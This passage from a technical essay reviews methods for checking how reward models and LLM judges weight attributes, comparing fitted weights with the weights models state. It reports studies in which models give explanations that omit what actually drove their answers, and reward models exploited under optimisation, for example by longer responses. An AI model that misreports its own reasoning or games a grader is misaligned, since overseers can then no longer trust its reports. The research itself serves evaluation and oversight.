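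They then generated n responses (up to 256) to each of 100 prompts, chose the response with the highest weighted sum, and compared that sum with the response's gold score. The gap grew with n, but less than for an ordinary reward model trained on the same gold labels. This suggests that a weighted sum of a few readable attributes can hold up better under selection than a more flexible model. In another test, two weighted sums fitted to separate halves of the data stayed much closer to each other than two ordinary reward models did, even at n = 256.

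The growing gap doesn't show how much the selection exploited flaws in the surrogates. Go and colleagues scaled every model's scores to a variance of 1. On that scale, a surrogate that correlates at 0.8 with the gold score will overestimate the responses it selects by about 0.35 at n = 16 and 0.57 at n = 256, even if the relation between the two scores is linear. The weighted sums may have had smaller gaps only because they matched the gold scores better to begin with. The models are also old and small, and the strongest attribute rater, GPT-3.5, was used only up to n = 16.

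They wanted a better reward model, so they didn't compare the surrogate's choices with the gold model's or trace the errors to particular attributes. A follow-up, *Dataset Featurization* (2025), fitted linear preference models to 50 features discovered from data. In one dataset, two of the three largest coefficients were for being longer and more detailed (0.170) and for giving minimal detail and context (−0.172), which are nearly the same attribute counted twice. No published study seems to have made the full comparison for a weighted sum meant to summarise a current reward model.

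Other studies test reward models under optimisation, using a stronger model's "gold" score in place of human judgement. They measure errors in the reward model rather than in a summary of it, but they show that testing under one kind of optimisation can't replace testing under another. Zhang and colleagues used both best-of-n selection, with n up to 405, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On prompts unlike the training data, a reward model with separate parts for quality and length slightly improved the gold score under selection but lowered it during PPO. Another method, which adds a text-generation task to reward training, did the reverse.

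Training can also change the attributes of the responses. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a Mistral-based reward model, its average response grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited final weights, the average was 285 words, and an LLM judge rated the quality slightly higher. A developer who relies on a weighted sum during training should repeat the comparison at regular checkpoints, using new responses from each one. If the sum's errors rise, the developer can rate some of those responses and refit the weights, or stop using the sum to predict what further training will reward.

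## Comparing fitted weights with the grader's stated weights

An analyst can also ask an LLM judge what it weighs, though this doesn't work for reward models, which return only a number. A few calls cost far less than rating thousands of responses on dozens of attributes, and the answer may include an attribute the analyst hadn't thought of. But the answer may be wrong, so the analyst should check it against the judge's verdicts.

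### Asking for weights and putting them on one scale

The analyst first has to choose whether to ask the judge for its weights or for its main reason for a particular verdict, because the correct answers can differ. In a pairwise sum, an attribute contributes its weight times the difference between the two responses on that attribute, wⱼdⱼ. Suppose a judge's weights are 0.6 per point of correctness and 0.2 per point of clarity. If two responses are equally correct but three points apart in clarity, clarity contributes 0.6 and correctness contributes nothing. A judge that names clarity as its main reason is right, although correctness has three times the weight. The analyst should therefore compare stated weights with fitted weights, and stated reasons with contributions.

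The simplest way to get weights is to ask for one number per attribute. Another is to ask, for every pair of attributes, which matters more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) checks these comparisons for consistency, revises the inconsistent ones, and then converts them into weights. Scoring with these weights picked the preferred response more accurately than equal weighting did, by up to 5.79 per cent. That makes them useful for building a grader, but it doesn't show that any existing grader used them.

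The comparison itself takes four steps:

1. Ask for the weights at least ten times, in separate conversations that don't contain the judge's own verdicts. Define each attribute and state its range, such as correctness from 1 to 10 or length from 100 to 900 words.
2. Fit weights to the judge's verdicts on cases that don't appear in those prompts.
3. Multiply each fitted weight by the attribute's range, then divide each set of weights by the total of its absolute values.
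4. Correlate the two sets, and estimate the reliability of each by repeating the questions and by fitting the weights on separate halves of the data.

A stated weight of "30" for length has no units, so comparing it with a fitted weight requires the range of each attribute. A fitted weight of 0.1 per hundred words comes to 0.8 points over a range of 800 words, and a fitted weight of 0.6 per point of correctness comes to 5.4 points over a range of nine points. If these are the only two attributes, length accounts for 13 per cent of the total and correctness for 87 per cent.

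Random error in either set lowers the correlation. Even if the judge's reports were accurate on average, the expected correlation would be only

√(reliability of the stated weights × reliability of the fitted weights).

If the stated weights have a reliability of 0.7 and the fitted weights 0.9, noise limits their expected correlation to 0.79, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.54 therefore corresponds to about 0.68 without the noise. The fitted weights of Cao and colleagues had reliabilities above 0.9, but they came from 50,013 pairs. If a small dataset gives fitted weights a reliability of 0.2, even accurate stated weights would correlate with them at only 0.37.

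### Reports of weights that researchers instilled

Researchers can check a model's stated weights more directly if they set the weights themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters. For example, Macbeth always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options had five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

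Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In ten separate conversations per character, each model reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving a decision. The researchers averaged the ten reports and compared the averages with the estimated weights.

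In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. In a third, they used 100 new characters with no instilled weights, so the choices reflected preferences the models already associated with characters such as Jean Valjean.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
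|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control, because the original models hadn't learned the random weights and common sense didn't help them guess. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore show some self-knowledge of their new preferences. For the existing weights, common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports, so those correlations are weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

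The correlations also depend on how many attributes counted for or against an option. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gives the right direction for every attribute, but no information about size, correlates with them at 0.87. Getting 81 per cent of the directions right would be enough for a correlation of 0.54, and 93 per cent for 0.74. An analyst studying an AI grader already knows that correctness raises the score and wants to know how much it counts compared with clarity. These correlations are a weak test of that.

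Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on choices might also have trained them to describe those choices correctly. For an analyst who only wants accurate weights, the mechanism matters less than whether the accuracy carries over to a new grader. The study tested accuracy only on decisions between options with several attributes. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people at about 0.80, close to the results for the trained models.

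### Reasons for individual choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models for the main reason behind a choice instead of weights. Four fairly small models, each run with more and with less reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes (efficacy, adherence, safety and durability for the drugs) and was better than the other option on at least one. The models answered in one line with their choice and the single most important attribute.

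For each theme, the researchers fitted the usual pairwise logistic sum to the choices on 400 problems and tested the fit on 100 more. They coded the attribute levels as −1, 0 and 1. Each problem had four versions, which combined two attribute orders with the two ways of assigning the A and B labels, and the models answered each version three times. An attribute's contribution is positive if it favours option A, and the "driver" is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice.

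The fitted model predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on the test problems, compared with 69.2 per cent for equal weights. The models named the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time, ranging from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano choosing software with less reasoning to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. The overall figure was no better, at 61.3 per cent, when the same models scored how decisive each attribute was in a fresh conversation. But the models weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced a drug's durability with its packaging symmetry or the thickness of its label border, the models named the replacement in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases.

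The 61.0 per cent agreement looks poor partly because the study requires the driver to support the predicted choice. When the prediction is wrong, a model that names an attribute that favours its actual choice can't match the driver. Without the wrong predictions, agreement would be up to 76 per cent (61.0 / 80.4).

However, some of the matches were easy because the chosen option was often better on only one attribute, which left one sensible reason to name. If the researchers sampled the levels evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would name the driver roughly two-thirds of the time. So the stated reasons seem to add only a little to what readers can infer from the choice alone.

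The next two results define the driver by the model's actual choice. The models named a different attribute 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the driver's lead over the next attribute was smallest, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter where it was largest. Many of the mismatches therefore occurred when the driver was only slightly ahead. But the driver also tends to have a large lead when no other attribute favours the choice, and in those cases the right answer is obvious.

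The best evidence comes from 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed. Freedman and Toni set one of the two to "medium" for both options and asked again. The choice changed in 59.6 per cent of cases when they did this to the driver, and in 30.6 per cent when they did it to the named attribute. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem differed 27 per cent of the time across all the models. In these cases, the fitted weights were a better guide to what mattered than the models' own reports.

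### Explanations tested by changing the question

Researchers can also test a model's explanations without fitting a weighted sum. In one example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the candidate who was now the woman 70 per cent of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

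The full method uses GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and write versions that each replace or remove one concept. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the average shift in the distribution of answers when that concept is changed, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distribution stays the same. Its "explanation-implied effect" is the share of the model's explanations that cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across a question's concepts, and a statistical model pools the estimates over 30 questions.

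On questions about social stereotypes, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30, respectively. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude on the medical questions), so we can't say which model was the most faithful. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it and always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

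An analyst could apply this to an LLM judge by editing one attribute of a response at a time and counting how often the judge's critiques cite each attribute. But the share of critiques that cite an attribute isn't a weight. If the critiques always mention one major and one minor reason, both reasons get the same score, even though the critiques are accurate. As Matton and colleagues acknowledge, the method can also miss the effect of correlated concepts. If the rest of the text still implies the information that an edit removed, the answer may not change even though the model relies on that information.

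### Stated weights as coordinates

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) instead varies a model's stated weights and measures how its answers change. The model first classifies a text, such as a film review, and gives a probability, a list of factors and an importance weight for each factor. LAMP merges the factors from ten such answers into five. It then makes small random changes to the weights and gives the model the text, the factors and the new weights, with an instruction to give a probability "by using the factors with respect to their importance weights". After 50 such changes, a linear regression estimates how the probability depends on the weights.

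The regression coefficients are easy to mistake for the model's own weights. Suppose a grader follows the instruction perfectly and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

LAMP varies the weights while keeping the text, and therefore x₁ and x₂, fixed. The slope for w₁ is x₁, the text's rating on the first factor. If the grader used x₁² instead, the score would still be linear in w₁, with a slope of x₁². So LAMP can find a perfectly linear relationship between the weights and the score even when the score depends non-linearly on the ratings.

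The relationships *LAMP* found were only roughly linear. An earlier 2025 version reports average R-squared values of 0.16 to 0.42 for four models on three datasets. The fits were worse where a model was confident, because changing the weights then hardly moved the probability. A standard test for curvature didn't reject a linear relationship in 466 of 529 fits. But with about 50 noisy points per fit, the test could easily miss a curve, and it usually won't reject a linear relationship when the weights have no effect.

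The researchers also had a language model rewrite the texts, then used the new stated weights to predict the new probabilities. For most models and datasets, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.85 or more. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between texts, because a fit to a glowing review will predict a high probability whatever the weights are.

LAMP therefore tests whether a model responds consistently when a prompt tells it to change its stated priorities, not whether those priorities produced the original answer. A judge that actually scored by length, but whose stated weights favoured evidence, could still give a different score when told to count evidence more heavily, and LAMP would find a large coefficient for evidence. Chen, Ko and colleagues wrote in the earlier version that they aimed to study consistency, not to test whether the factors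 were causally correct. The published version drops "linear" from both its title and the method's full name.

### Three readings of a mismatch

If a judge's stated weight for length is zero but the regression gives length a clearly positive weight, either the stated weight or the regression could be wrong. In an earlier example, noisy ratings led the regression to give length a false weight, even though the grader scored only correctness. A stated weight of zero for length would have been accurate for that grader.

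A third possibility is that the stated and fitted weights measure different things. The judge might be describing what a good grader should weigh, repeating its rubric, or thinking of essays when the analyst fitted the weights to short factual answers. It might also mean something different by "clarity" than the person who rated clarity. In the decisiveness scores that Freedman and Toni collected, for example, three of the eight model settings gave a positive score to 87 to 89 per cent of attributes on which the two options were tied. A tied attribute can't have decided the choice, so those models were probably reporting in part how much it matters in general.

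Two checks together can separate these readings. The first is to edit one attribute at a time, as described earlier, in responses used in the fit. The second is to ask the judge again about those cases, using the regression's attribute definitions and ranges, without showing it the fitted weights.

| Reading | Score changes after edits | Answers to the matched question |
|---|---|---|
| The report is wrong | Match the fitted weights | Still disagree with the fitted weights |
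| The fit is wrong | Match the stated weights | Still disagree with the fitted weights |
| They answer different questions | Match the fitted weights | Now agree with the fitted weights |

Edits alone can't distinguish the first reading from the third, because both predict changes that match the fitted weights. If the changes match neither set of weights, both sets may be wrong, or the effects may vary too much between responses for any single weight to describe them.

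A more flexible fit can test whether the straight-line form causes the mismatch, which is one part of the second reading. Freedman and Toni tried one model with separate effects for one-step and two-step differences, and another that estimated a probability for each combination of differences. The named attribute matched the driver in 61.0 per cent of cases with the linear model, 60.9 with the first alternative and 60.5 with the second. Curved effects therefore don't explain the mismatch. The evidence on interactions is weaker, because each theme had fewer than two training problems per possible combination, and the second alternative filled the gaps with predictions from the first.

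### What people say they value

The same problem of matching questions arises when people report their own priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset, who said how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them and then rated different models' responses. It tested whether people who said they cared more about an attribute, relative to the other six, also rewarded it more in their ratings.

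The result depended on how they measured the attributes. The average relationship was indistinguishable from zero (0.00, standard error 0.09) when they used properties of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a measure of safety, but clearly positive (0.85, standard error 0.23) when they used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. Had they used only the text measures, people would have seemed not to know their own priorities. But the opinions were averaged over many people, which makes them more reliable and may explain some of the difference.

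Length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features measured, but the survey didn't cover it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt got 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, after controlling for the other features. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight.

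Weights fitted to one person were almost pure noise, because most people had only about six conversations. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at 0.02 on average, while the reasons people gave for their choices correlated at 0.55 to 0.76. With that much noise, even a perfectly self-aware person's stated weights would correlate with the fitted ones at no more than about 0.2. An analyst can avoid this problem with an LLM judge, because it can grade thousands of responses. The results for length also suggest asking a judge about concrete features by name, for example whether it would score an answer higher or lower if the answer were 200 words shorter with the same content.
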